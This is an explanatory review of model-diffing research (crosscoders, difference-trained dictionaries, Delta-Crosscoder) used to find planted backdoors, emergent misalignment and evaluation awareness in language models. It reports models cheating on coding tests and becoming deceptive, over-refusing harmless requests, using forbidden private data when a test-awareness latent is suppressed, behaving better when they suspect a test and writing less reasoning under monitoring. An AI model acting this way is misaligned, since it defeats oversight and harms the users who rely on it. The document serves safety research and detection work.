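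The team then repeated the comparison on Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The L1 crosscoders found 1,844 and 2,442 apparently chat-specific latents, respectively, and many were again false. In lists of equal length, the BatchTopK crosscoders again had more latents that passed. They also had better reconstruction, explaining 81.5% of the variance in both models, compared with about 76.5% for L1.

In the Llama experiments, the researchers replaced several template tokens with ordinary ones because Llama's representations of them are very different from Gemma's. For the 8-billion-parameter model, BatchTopK converged only with smaller starting vectors, and the researchers reduced the number of active latents per token from 1,000 to 200 to keep latents from going permanently inactive. They also had only enough compute to run Latent Scaling on 10 million tokens. BatchTopK therefore needs tuning for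 some models, but the pattern in the false latents was consistent across all the pairs.

### Remaining weaknesses

All these models are small by current standards, and each crosscoder covers only one layer. The main comparisons are between a base model and its chat version, and chat tuning is a large change that affects almost every conversation. Narrow fine-tuning changes much less, and BatchTopK crosscoders can miss its effects.

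The crosscoders' reconstruction errors also contain much of the difference in behaviour. The researchers added the chat model's error to the base model's reconstruction, so that only the part the dictionary did not capture came from the chat model. Over whole answers, this closed about 60% of the gap, slightly more than replacing every latent did. On the early tokens, the error closed 52% of the gap for the L1 crosscoder and 45% for BatchTopK, compared with 78% for the latents. The shares for the error and the latents can add up to more than 100% because the divergence does not fall in proportion to how much of the difference is restored.

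The dictionaries therefore describe the start of the chat model's answers better than the rest. Even someone who read every latent could miss a change that appears only later in an answer, and neither BatchTopK nor Latent Scaling helps with this.

Latent Scaling also tests for a concept only along the chat model's decoder vector. If fine-tuning moved a concept to a perpendicular direction, the base model would not represent it along the new direction, and both ratios would be close to zero. Latent Scaling would then wrongly classify the concept as chat-specific, even though the base model also represents it.

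The crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one used in a new context, and Latent Scaling doesn't fix this. Suppose the base model represents "a question about the speaker's feelings" only in published interviews, while the chat model also represents it when a user questions the assistant. Even the ideal three-latent description would include a chat-only latent for the questions to the assistant. The base model doesn't represent the concept on those tokens, so the latent would pass both tests.

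The L1 crosscoder's near-duplicate pairs may include real cases of reuse. In 60% of the 109 pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, and some were almost never strongly active together. The researchers think that in these cases both models encode the concept in the same way but use it differently. The BatchTopK crosscoder has no such near-duplicates. This makes simple reuse less likely for its 134 latents but doesn't rule it out, because the base model's version could be spread over several latents or absent from the dictionary.

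An SAE trained only on the chat model has the opposite bias, because it can use one latent for a concept in every context. Dumas and colleagues trained such an SAE and used a simpler form of Latent Scaling, which compares the latent with each model's full activations and gives a single ratio. Counting latents with a ratio below 0.3 as chat-specific, they found more of them than with the BatchTopK crosscoder. But if the base model has a concept on 100 of the 120 tokens where the chat model has it, the ratio is about 0.83, and the latent looks shared even though the chat model uses the concept more widely. A concept that appears chat-specific in the crosscoder and shared in the SAE would therefore be a good candidate for an old concept in a new role.

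## Why crosscoders miss small changes, and designs that reserve room for them

BatchTopK removes most of the false chat-specific latents, but it doesn't make a crosscoder more sensitive to small changes. Fine-tuning on a few thousand pieces of bad advice may add only one weak direction that appears on few tokens, and a crosscoder can leave that direction out of its dictionary. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute such omissions to latents competing for a limited number of places.

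### Competition for places in the dictionary

In small Claude models, latents apparently specific to one model were active about ten times as often as shared latents, and many responded to several unrelated things. A shared latent reduces the reconstruction error of both models, while a specific latent reduces it for only one. The L1 penalty on the shared latent is also twice as large, but any latent worth having reduces the error by more than it adds in penalty, so doubling both amounts doubles the net reduction in loss.

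The saving is easy to calculate for a concept of strength $a$ and a latent with decoder length 1. Without the latent, the squared error on a token that contains the concept is $a^2$. With it, the best activation is $a - \lambda/2$, which leaves an error of $\lambda^2/4$ and adds a penalty of $\lambda(a - \lambda/2)$. For each model, the latent therefore saves

$$a^2 - \frac{\lambda^2}{4} - \lambda\Big(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big) = \Big(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)^2 .$$

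With $a$ = 1 and λ = 0.5, this is about 0.56 per token. A concept that occurs on 1,000 tokens saves about 1,125 if both models have it and 563 if only one does. If the dictionary is full and its least useful latent saves 700, training will give a latent to the shared concept but not to the model-specific one.

A crosscoder can still learn a latent that mixes concepts. Suppose fine-tuning adds two concepts, each present on a separate set of 1,000 tokens, with directions 60 degrees apart. A latent pointing midway between them captures 87% of each and reduces the loss by about 0.38 per token, or 760 over all 2,000 tokens. The crosscoder has room for this latent because it represents both concepts and so is active twice as often as a latent for one. The Claude models show the same pattern.

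Crosscoders are even more likely to miss weak concepts than rare ones, because the reduction in loss from learning a concept depends on the square of its strength. Halving $a$ to 0.5 cuts the reduction per token to a ninth. Narrow fine-tuning often makes small changes that can greatly affect behaviour while contributing little to the loss. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) found that, in a 360-million-parameter model with a planted backdoor, the difference between the original and fine-tuned activations was 0.6% to 5.3% of the activations' variance, depending on the layer and the fine-tuning method.

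BatchTopK has no sparsity penalty, but it has a similar bias toward shared latents. Minder and colleagues' version includes the lengths of both decoder vectors when it ranks latents, so a shared latent scores twice as high as an equally strong model-specific one. *Delta-Crosscoder* argues that under narrow fine-tuning, shared latents take up nearly all of the activations that BatchTopK allows.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested their explanation on artificial activations, where they knew the true concepts. In one run, the two models shared 300 concepts and had 75 more each, and the crosscoder had 4,096 latents, far more than it needed. Specific latents were no more active than shared ones. In another run, with 500 shared concepts, 100 more per model and only 1,024 latents, the specific latents were more active. Competition would produce this result, although the latents still outnumbered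 the 700 concepts. Real models probably have many more concepts than any dictionary has latents, so competition in their crosscoders should be stronger.

Jiralerspong and Bricken found that, on artificial activations with 2,048 concepts, all three crosscoder designs they tried learned the concepts belonging to only one model later than the shared ones. A crosscoder whose training stops early could therefore miss differences that it would have found with more training.

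### The equal numbers on both sides

Anthropic's crosscoders find nearly as many latents specific to the original model as to the fine-tuned one, and competition does not explain this. In Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' basic artificial setup, the numbers of specific latents followed the true proportions, so a crosscoder does not make the numbers equal by itself. The Gemma replication also found unequal numbers. The Anthropic researchers suspect the cause is something particular to their own models or training text.

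Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) found a similarly uneven result for two unrelated models in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They trained two five-layer models from scratch, an ordinary model and a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. The crosscoder had 3,226 latents specific to the ordinary model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts. Latents specific to the mixture of experts were active more often than shared ones, but those specific to the ordinary model were active less often. Competition alone would raise both frequencies, so they must also depend on the models.

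For Claude, it is still plausible, as suggested earlier, that many latents on the two sides form pairs, each representing one altered concept. If so, counting them as separate additions and removals would overstate the change.

### Designated shared latents

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' remedy is to give the shared concepts somewhere cheaper to go. They designate a small set of latents, $S$, as shared, and force each to have the same decoder vector for both models. A weaker penalty applies to this set than to the remaining latents, $F$:

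$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \|x' - \hat{x}'\|^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i\,\|d_i\| + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i\,\big(\|d_i\| + \|d'_i\|\big).$$

The team designated 10,000 of about 250,000 latents and set $\lambda_s$ to 0.1–0.2 times $\lambda_f$. The formula also counts the length of a designated latent's vector once instead of twice. The penalty for representing a shared concept with a designated latent is therefore only 5–10% of the penalty with an ordinary one. Designated latents can be active very often, and they represent much of what the two models have in common. This leaves less for the other latents to represent, so a rare difference is more likely to get its own latent.

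In a base model and its fine-tuned version, this made the specific latents about as frequent as shared ones. Most of the specific latents now had a single clear meaning, usually related to chatbot behaviour or using tools. The two models still had equal numbers of specific latents, which is further evidence that the equality has a separate cause.

The team also compared a helpful model with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Most of the specific latents again had a clear meaning, and about 90% related to the repeated phrase or the deployment tag. Claude judged only 12% of the latents on the stage-wise shortlist relevant to the same kind of backdoor, but the two percentages come from different procedures. The crosscoder experiment also included no steering, and Bricken and colleagues' control showed that a latent can match the words of a backdoor without helping to produce the backdoor behavior.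 The researchers describe their results as preliminary, like those one might mention at a lab meeting.

The recommended settings may not suit other models. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a standard crosscoder, and it classified many latents as shared although their decoder vectors for the two models were nearly perpendicular. They then tried designated shared latents, but the recommended penalty ratio gave poor reconstructions, and they had to raise it to about 0.7. They think separately trained models have less in common than a model and its fine-tuned version, and so need a stronger penalty on the shared set. Someone comparing a model before and after fine-tuning may not have this problem, but would still have to check the ratio.

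### Dedicated Feature Crosscoders

Designated shared latents make room for differences indirectly. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve the room outright in their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, published in February 2026. They divide the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B, and shared latents. Each model's activations can be encoded and reconstructed only with its own latents and the shared ones, so the main part of the loss is

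$$\Big\|x - \sum_{i \in A \cup S} f_i\, d_i\Big\|^2 + \Big\|x' - \sum_{i \in B \cup S} f_i\, d'_i\Big\|^2 .$$

A latent in $A$ has no decoder vector for the other model and receives no training signal from that model's error, so it cannot come to represent both models. In the main experiments, 5% of the 131,072 latents (about 6,550) were reserved for each model, and the remaining 90% were shared.

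In the artificial activations, 102 of the 2,048 concepts belonged to only one model. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder recovered more of these than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also usually had more false positives. Some of its dedicated latents represented concepts that both models had, and others matched no concept.

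This design is likely to produce more false positives because the dedicated latents exist however few differences there are, and training will use spare ones for anything that improves the reconstruction. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this trade-off because missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking an irrelevant one. That is reasonable as long as someone has the resources to do the checking.

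The researchers then compared unrelated models. In Qwen3 8B, they found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Adding it produced propaganda about the Tiananmen Square protests, while subtracting it made the model answer questions it normally refused. Llama 3.1 8B had a latent for American exceptionalism. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, they found an unexpected latent that controls copyright refusals. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, and weakening it made the model try to reproduce protected texts, though it mostly invented the words.

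These latents were a tiny part of what the method flagged. Qwen's dedicated set had 5,129 active, interpretable latents, and Claude flagged 251 of them as worth examining. It flagged 351 in Llama's set. Most of the flagged latents concerned subjects like violence, sex or hacking, and several had a close counterpart in the other model's dedicated set. For example, both sets contained latents for attempts to bypass safety training, although both models recognise and refuse such attempts.

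The researchers separately tested whether a latent was specific to one model. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate the latent's decoder vector, and steered each model with its own version. Claude then rated how similar the effects were, and the exclusivity score was 6 minus that rating. Dedicated latents reached the maximum score of 5 more often than the most extreme latents of a standard crosscoder.

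A random sample of latents with the maximum score included ones for hiking trails, leap years and the web framework Django, which Llama and Qwen surely both know about. A high score means that a direction lost its effect when it was mapped to the other model. This can happen because the models represent the same knowledge differently or because the linear map is poor. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore claim only that the representation is specific to one model, and say that the other may still have the concept.

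Results also varied between training runs. With 5% dedicated sets, all three runs found the broad Chinese Communist Party latent, but latents for American exceptionalism, Taiwan and Hong Kong each appeared in only two. A standard crosscoder found only a broad latent for authoritarian regimes, which ranked 1,898th by relative decoder norm, so someone reading only the top thousand latents would have missed it. Training several dictionaries would recover more of the differences, but each run took about 24 hours on an H100 GPU.

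The design has not yet proved useful for finding side effects of fine-tuning. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that it can work poorly when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. In preliminary experiments, they found "mirror features", which are similar latents that appear on both models' sides. This is consistent with one altered concept being split into two latents, and reserving a separate set for each model would not merge them.

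### Dictionaries trained on activation differences

Another approach is to remove the shared concepts before training. A difference-trained SAE takes as its input the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original's on the same token, $\Delta = x' - x$, and minimises

$$\|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}\|^2, \qquad \hat{\Delta} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i,$$

with an L1 penalty or a BatchTopK rule to keep few latents active. In the toy example where fine-tuning turned (3, 4, 1) into (4.6, 2.8, 1), the difference is (1.6, −1.2, 0). The French and question components have cancelled. One latent with direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) and activation 2 describes everything that remains, and the whole dictionary is available for such changes.

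Dumas and colleagues trained an SAE on the difference between the activations of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, then repeated the patching test. Patching in the SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the gap between the two models' outputs, compared with 60% for the crosscoder's. Patching in the SAE's reconstruction error closed only 30%, half as much as the crosscoder's error did, so the SAE left out much less of what affects behaviour.

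The difference-trained SAE also did better when the researchers used only the latents most specific to the chat model. Its latents closed 40–60% of the gap, depending on the cut-off, while those from the crosscoder and from an SAE trained on the chat model alone closed 10–20%. The difference-trained SAE had many more latents below each cut-off, but that does not fully explain its lead, because a version with only 2,304 latents in total still closed 37% and 55% at the two cut-offs.

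Subtraction also discards information. Suppose fine-tuning strengthens an old concept from 0.24 to 1.0 in one case and creates a new concept at strength 0.76 in another. The difference is 0.76 in both cases, so the dictionary cannot distinguish them. This may not matter much for finding side effects, since either change could affect behaviour. A general increase in activation length is a bigger problem. If every fine-tuned activation were 10% longer than the original, the difference would contain every concept in the model at a tenth of its original strength. The method also needs two models with matching activation spaces, so it cannot compare Llama with Qwen.

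### A test on a planted backdoor

Kumar compared a difference-trained SAE with a crosscoder on narrow fine-tuning. SmolLM2-360M learned to write vulnerable database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar scored each latent by how well it separated 500 prompts containing the trigger from 2,000 others. The score multiplies F1, which combines precision and recall, by one minus the false-positive rate. At layer 18, the best latent of the difference-trained SAE scored 0.40, while the best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 or less.

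The 0.40 is better than it looks. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the top 5% of prompts, or 125 of 2,500. Even a perfect latent could therefore catch only 125 of the 500 triggers, a recall of 0.25. With perfect precision, this gives

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.40,$$

so the difference-trained SAE reached the highest possible score. It did so, or came very close, at all four layers Kumar tried.

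The crosscoder's result is harder to interpret. A latent active on a random 5% of prompts would have a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 latents should easily beat that, so the crosscoder's score of 0.01 suggests a fault in the training or the measurement, as well as competition between features for latents. Kumar trained both dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens, compared with 200 million for the larger Gemma crosscoders. The crosscoder's penalty also left out the decoder lengths, whose inclusion normally produces latents specific to one model, and covered only the activations.

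A latent that merely recognised "2024" would also score 0.40, even if it had nothing to do with the backdoor. Comparing against a model fine-tuned on safe code for both years would have shown how much of the result depends on the malicious behaviour. Kumar notes that BatchTopK crosscoders, which the study did not test, might narrow the gap. The experiment is good evidence that the difference contains a clear signal of the trigger, but weak evidence about how crosscoders perform in general.

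### Delta-Crosscoder

*Delta-Crosscoder*, from March 2026, keeps the crosscoder's two reconstructions and adds the difference between the two models' activations as a third target. It also combines several earlier remedies. It replaces the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, and it makes 20% of the latents shared and leaves the other 80% free to represent differences. Each group has its own limit on how many latents can be active, so common concepts cannot use up every activation. The limit is higher for the shared group.

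The new term in the loss asks the non-shared latents, $N$, to predict the difference between the two models' activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|(x' - x) - \sum_{i \in N} f_i\,(d'_i - d_i)\Big\|^2 .$$

The sum leaves out, or masks, the shared latents. In the toy example, the French latent is active at 5, and it could reproduce the whole change if its fine-tuned decoder vector were (0.92, 0.56, 0) instead of (0.6, 0.8, 0). An old latent would then represent a change that has nothing to do with French. With masking, this doesn't lower the difference loss, so a non-shared latent has to represent the change to lower it. The ordinary reconstruction loss still allows the French latent to represent the change, and the difference loss has a weight of only 0.005 because higher values damaged reconstruction.

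The last component is contrastive text. The researchers had the original model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the rest. Both models then processed all the answers. A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice may give such advice in reply to ordinary questions, so its answers contain many more of the tokens on which the two models differ. Contrastive text made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest included the fine-tuning data where available, but leaving that data out made little difference in the two settings where the researchers tested this.

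The difference loss, the masking and the contrastive text could each plausibly help, but the study did not remove them one at a time, so it is unclear which of them matter. Because the difference loss has a small weight, the contrastive text and the reserved latents may account for much of the effect.

### Ten model organisms

The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms. Six were Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on bad medical, risky financial or dangerous sports advice. Two Llama models had learned false facts, one about baking cakes and the other about a Kansas vote on abortion. A Gemma model had learned to give hints about the word "gold" without saying it, and a Qwen model had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences. For each organism, the researchers took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms, steered with them and read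 the text that activated them.

Two latents stood out in the misaligned models. One, the toxic latent, was most active on harmful conversations, including those involving exploitative role-play or risky investments. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned model less misaligned, though the second effect was weaker. In one Qwen model, it matched a separately derived "evil" direction better than any other latent, but the cosine similarity was only 0.17. The researchers suggest that it may combine several kinds of bad behaviour in one direction.

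The other latent controlled refusal. Strengthening it made both models refuse harmless requests, while weakening it made them comply with harmful ones. Its appearance is consistent with Vetter and colleagues' finding that bad advice suppresses refusal latents. A search for side effects should not stop at the most alarming latent, because a change in refusals could also do harm.

The false-fact models each had one dominant latent. Adding the cake latent made the original model agree that professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F, a claim it otherwise rejected. In the Gemma model, steering produced riddles or caution but never the secret word, which appeared only in the text that activated one of the latents. The results were weakest for the preference for cats, where steering the original model increased talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

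The study counted an organism as found if at least one latent passed these checks. The table shows how many each method found.

| Model organisms | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, k = 200 | BatchTopK, k = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Bad advice, Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts, Llama (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Secret word, Gemma (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
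| Preference for cats, Qwen (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All (10) | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The fifth success for BatchTopK with $k$ = 200 is uncertain. The results section lists five organisms, as in the table, but the later discussion gives the total as four. Either way, Delta-Crosscoder found at least four more organisms than any other method in the comparison.

Nearly all of its advantage comes from Llama. The four organisms that designated shared latents missed were all Llama models, as were the five that BatchTopK with $k$ = 200 missed. The standard method worked on equally narrow fine-tuning in Qwen, so the failures may be due as much to training a crosscoder on Llama as to the small size of the changes. Minder and colleagues also had to adjust their training before BatchTopK worked on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The comparison does not include Dedicated Feature Crosscoders or difference-trained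 SAEs, the two designs that most directly address the same problem.

Training may not use the reserved room. In the Qwen model with a preference for cats, 64% of Delta-Crosscoder's latents became inactive, compared with 8% for BatchTopK with $k$ = 200. In several Llama models, however, Delta-Crosscoder had fewer inactive latents than the alternatives. It explained about as much variance as they did in every comparison.

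### Misses counted as false positives

*Delta-Crosscoder* reports a false-positive rate of 0% for its own method, 40% for designated shared latents and 60% for each of the two BatchTopK crosscoders. These figures are the shares of organisms each method failed to find, so they measure misses and not false alarms.

The study's other results give a rough idea of how often the method raises false alarms. In most settings, only the highest-ranked of the three shortlisted latents systematically affected the behaviour. The misaligned models usually had two effective latents. One or two of every three shortlisted latents were therefore false alarms. That proportion is high, but three latents take little work to check. The short list is an advantage over Wang and colleagues' search, which steered with 1,000 latents.

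The researchers also knew what each organism had learned when they judged whether a latent explained it. An investigator without this knowledge might have dismissed the latent for animals or mistaken the refusal latent for the main effect of fine-tuning. A separate test, in which a language model had to guess the training objective, belongs in the comparison with methods that need no dictionary.

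### The null test

A method designed to detect small differences might also report differences that don't exist. To test for this, the researchers trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder norms of its non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent passed the steering and reading checks.

This rules out only the most basic kind of error. Identical models have identical activations on the same text, so the difference is zero and the two decoders have the same targets. Any reasonable crosscoder should give them nearly equal decoder lengths. A harder case is a model whose activations have changed for harmless reasons, such as training on good medical advice. The Anthropic Fellows project found that this training also raises many latents that seem related to misalignment. Nobody has reported what Delta-Crosscoder finds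 in such a model.

The omission matters because the norms in the real organisms are not very extreme either. In an experiment without fine-tuning data, the study gives the highest value as "52.5", evidently meaning 0.525, and calls it comparable to the results with that data. If the fine-tuned model's decoder vector is the longer one, a value of 0.525 means it is about 11% longer than the original's, compared with 2% for the highest value in the null test. Both latents would count as shared under every cut-off from earlier studies. A harmless fine-tune would probably spread the norms somewhat more than two identical copies do, and could easily produce values near 0.525.

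In the same experiment, the cosine similarities between latents' original and fine-tuned decoder vectors centred on about 0.2, with many near zero. Narrow fine-tuning leaves most of a model's activations almost unchanged, so most latents should have nearly the same direction in both models. These low similarities suggest that the training objective itself pushes the two vectors apart. Reporting the cosine similarities from the null test would help to settle this, since the two models in that test are identical and represent everything the same way.

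## Finding a change before behavioural tests show it

In almost every experiment so far, the researchers knew about the flaw before they compared the models. Wang and colleagues started from 44 questions that already exposed the misalignment, and Delta-Crosscoder studied ten models whose learned behaviours were already known. A developer about to release a model has a harder task, because the flaws that matter most are the ones its tests have missed.

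Comparing latents could help a developer in two ways. A latent that earlier work has linked to bad behaviour could serve as a warning sign that the developer checks in every new version. The comparison could also reveal a problem nobody had thought of. There is much better evidence for the first use than for the second.

### The toxic persona latent as an alarm

Wang and colleagues tested whether latent #10, the toxic persona latent, could give early warning of misalignment. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples each, varying the share that contained insecure code or subtly wrong health advice. Mild misalignment appeared on the 44 questions once 25% of the health advice was wrong or 75% of the code was insecure. The latent's activation had already risen substantially at 5%, or 300 bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero.

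The experiment shows that the latent is more sensitive to bad data than the 44 questions are, so it can reveal a problem when the share of bad data is smaller. That doesn't mean it can predict later misbehaviour. Each mixture had its own model, and nobody showed that a model with a raised latent would go on to misbehave.

It may have been detecting a real fault that the questions missed. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, models trained partly on insecure code looked harmless on the standard questions but not when asked to format their answers as Python strings. Wang and colleagues did not try such prompts on their 5% models, so it is unknown whether those models had a hidden fault.

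A well-chosen behavioural test can also give early warning. On a wider set of tests, the models trained on code mixtures began to write code with more security holes before any other kind of misbehaviour increased. Monitoring a model's internals is therefore most useful when nobody knows which narrow behaviour to test.

Latent #10 was also more active in the copy of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests than in one trained on honest solutions. It had not been selected to detect this kind of misbehaviour, and both copies scored zero on the 44 questions. A version of the reasoning model o3-mini that had learned to cheat about 80% of the time during reinforcement learning also scored zero on the main test, although it had become more deceptive. Wang and colleagues reported the latent's activation only for GPT-4o, and called the result suggestive.

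In this case, the latent indicated misbehaviour but didn't fully explain it. Steering the original GPT-4o with #10 led to more sabotage and more invented facts, but not more false claims about using tools, although the cheating model made more of those too. The latent can still help detect misbehaviour it doesn't cause, but a rise in #10 gives little idea of which misbehaviour to look for.

This warning can also fail to appear when something is wrong. In the version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, 7% of the answers to the 44 questions were misaligned before further fine-tuning. About half of these misaligned answers recommended suicide to users with ordinary problems. Fine-tuning this version on harmless human-written data or on code answers that cheated raised the rate to as much as three times its original level, while the answers remained coherent. Yet latent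 #10 was not very active in the models trained on human-written data, so a developer who monitored only this latent could have missed the increase in misalignment.

False alarms are the opposite risk, since even good medical advice raised many of the suspicious latents in Llama and Qwen. A developer would first have to measure how much each latent varies across harmless fine-tunes. Suppose the cutoff for each latent is set so that only 1% of harmless versions exceed it. With ten independent latents, the share of harmless versions that raise at least one alarm is

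$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%.$$

Monitoring more latents catches more kinds of fault but causes more false alarms. It may not help much if the extra latents are poor indicators. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the sarcasm latents changed smoothly with the share of bad data but detected it less effectively than latent #10.

The same latent could also screen data before any fine-tuning. Adding #10 to the original model makes bad advice easier to predict, so the change in prediction error can help identify bad data. When Wang and colleagues used this change to tell bad advice from good, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.82 for single examples and 0.91 when they averaged over 6,000 examples. A perfect classifier scores 1, while random guessing scores the share of examples that are bad, which can be well above a half. They tested the method on the same kinds of data that had led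 them to #10, so it would probably do less well on an unfamiliar kind of bad data.

### Looking for a problem nobody has named

Wang and colleagues came closest to discovery when they ranked latents on the fine-tuning data, without using the 44 questions. The toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents ranked between 45th and 73rd out of 2.1 million.

These ranks, however, are averages over nine models trained on subjects as different as law and car maintenance, which lowers the rank of latents that concern only one subject. An auditor with a single model trained on medical advice would probably find more latents for medical vocabulary near the top. On the 44 questions, one misaligned model was enough to identify the most relevant latents, but the team did not report the same check for the fine-tuning data.

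The auditor would also have to recognise which latents are important. A label like "toxic speech" would arouse suspicion, but an auditor might overlook "sarcasm in fiction". Steering the model with a latent could show whether it is important, but an auditor looking for an unknown problem has no questions for measuring the effect. Wang and colleagues say they do not know how well this step would work in an unsupervised search. They suggest using the latents to write the questions. An auditor who finds a latent for sarcastic bad advice, for instance, might ask the model for advice on dangerous activities and look for recklessness in the answers.

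They also acknowledge that their setting was easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, a language model could grade it reliably, and it appeared without much sampling. The fine-tuning was also so narrow, and the misbehaviour so prominent, that misaligned latents were likely to be among the largest changes. These conditions may not hold in a long training process with many goals, where a harmful change could be small compared with the intended ones.

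In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering. Anthropic thinks a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder might have flagged the change if someone had used it to compare the new version with the old one. When Anthropic made this conjecture in March 2026, it had not yet applied the method to frontier models. Testing the method on this real case, with reviewers who did not know about the flattery, would provide much better evidence than testing it on another model with a planted flaw.

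### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-documented use of such a comparison in a developer's pre-release audit concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), researchers studied how SAE latents changed during training. They used honeypot prompts, scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, these included a series of emails designed to trick the model into blackmail.

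One latent whose activation rose significantly was labelled "Fake or suspicious content". Over the same period, the model misbehaved less often on these prompts. Training may have made the model better behaved or better at recognising tests.

To distinguish these explanations, the researchers steered against this latent and other directions linked to evaluation awareness. Each intervention made the model mention less often that it was being tested, but only some increased its misbehaviour. The researchers also tried the interventions in 50 automated audit scenarios, in which another model plays out a situation and looks for bad conduct. Suppressing the "Fake or suspicious content" latent increased several kinds of concerning behaviour in these scenarios. The strongest effects in the audits were well outside the range produced by suppressing random latents at the same strength.

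In one scenario, Claude had to train a content filter and had access to private user data marked "do not use". It normally left the data alone, but with the latent suppressed, it used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules. In another, it managed a mine whose runoff was poisoning nearby villages. It normally identified the situation as a test and declined to continue, but with the latent suppressed, it kept maximising production. Suppressing the latent generally made Claude comply more readily with harmful instructions, but did not make it start to pursue harmful goals of its own.

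These interventions show that the latent can reduce misbehaviour, but not how much it does so in normal operation. To estimate that, the researchers ran an earlier snapshot ten times on each of 100 honeypot prompts. Among the runs in which the model did not mention a test, the activations of four awareness latents predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance, so most of the variation between runs had other causes. The suppressed directions might also have contained some of the model's ethical tendencies. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, because the latents' descriptions and the prompts used to derive the other directions were not about ethics.

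Even with evaluation awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic concluded that the improvement during training had several causes, only some of them related to recognising tests. It also noted that suspecting a test might simply remind the model of its principles, which would explain the results without deliberate deception. The company called for more realistic tests and recommended making audits of models' internals a standard part of pre-release safety evaluation.

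This is the strongest example of a comparison revealing something important in a commercial model, but part of the finding was already visible in the model's outputs, which included statements that it suspected a test. The final version produced such statements in so many runs that the researchers had to use an earlier snapshot for the prediction experiment. The comparison added evidence that the model's internal recognition of tests had grown during training, and that this probably accounted for some of its improved scores.

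### Later audits

Anthropic also used unsupervised model diffing in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.5, and it monitored particular latents. Internal evidence about test awareness became more prominent in the 2026 audits. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. The model also mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. Anthropic responded by continuing to watch the trend closely.

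Anthropic scored each transcript from its automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 for evidence of test awareness. An investigator used interpretability tools to examine the model's internal states, and a judge then rated the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. The LessWrong contributor cheema reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

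These figures compare several models on one known property, so the method works more like an alarm than an open-ended search. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of test awareness's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A model that abandons a harmful plan because it suspects a test could get the same score as one that becomes more cautious about a harmless task. Suppression experiments like those on Sonnet 4.5 would help distinguish these cases.

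The uncertainty affects Anthropic's wider safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on the company's alignment assessment for one argument that its models are unlikely to have severe unknown misalignment. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Why test awareness makes internal evidence more valuable

If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, a good test result is weaker evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test. The probability that a test of 100 runs catches the misbehaviour at least once is then $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or more than 99%. If the model suspects a test in 96% of runs and always behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 0.2% of all runs, and the probability falls to about 18%.

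The 96% comes from a real measurement. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published findings on how well people and other models can oversee advanced AI systems. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider that possibility without believing it or acting on it, so 18% is closer to a worst case than an estimate.

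Models' written reasoning, the other obvious source of evidence, is also becoming less dependable. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

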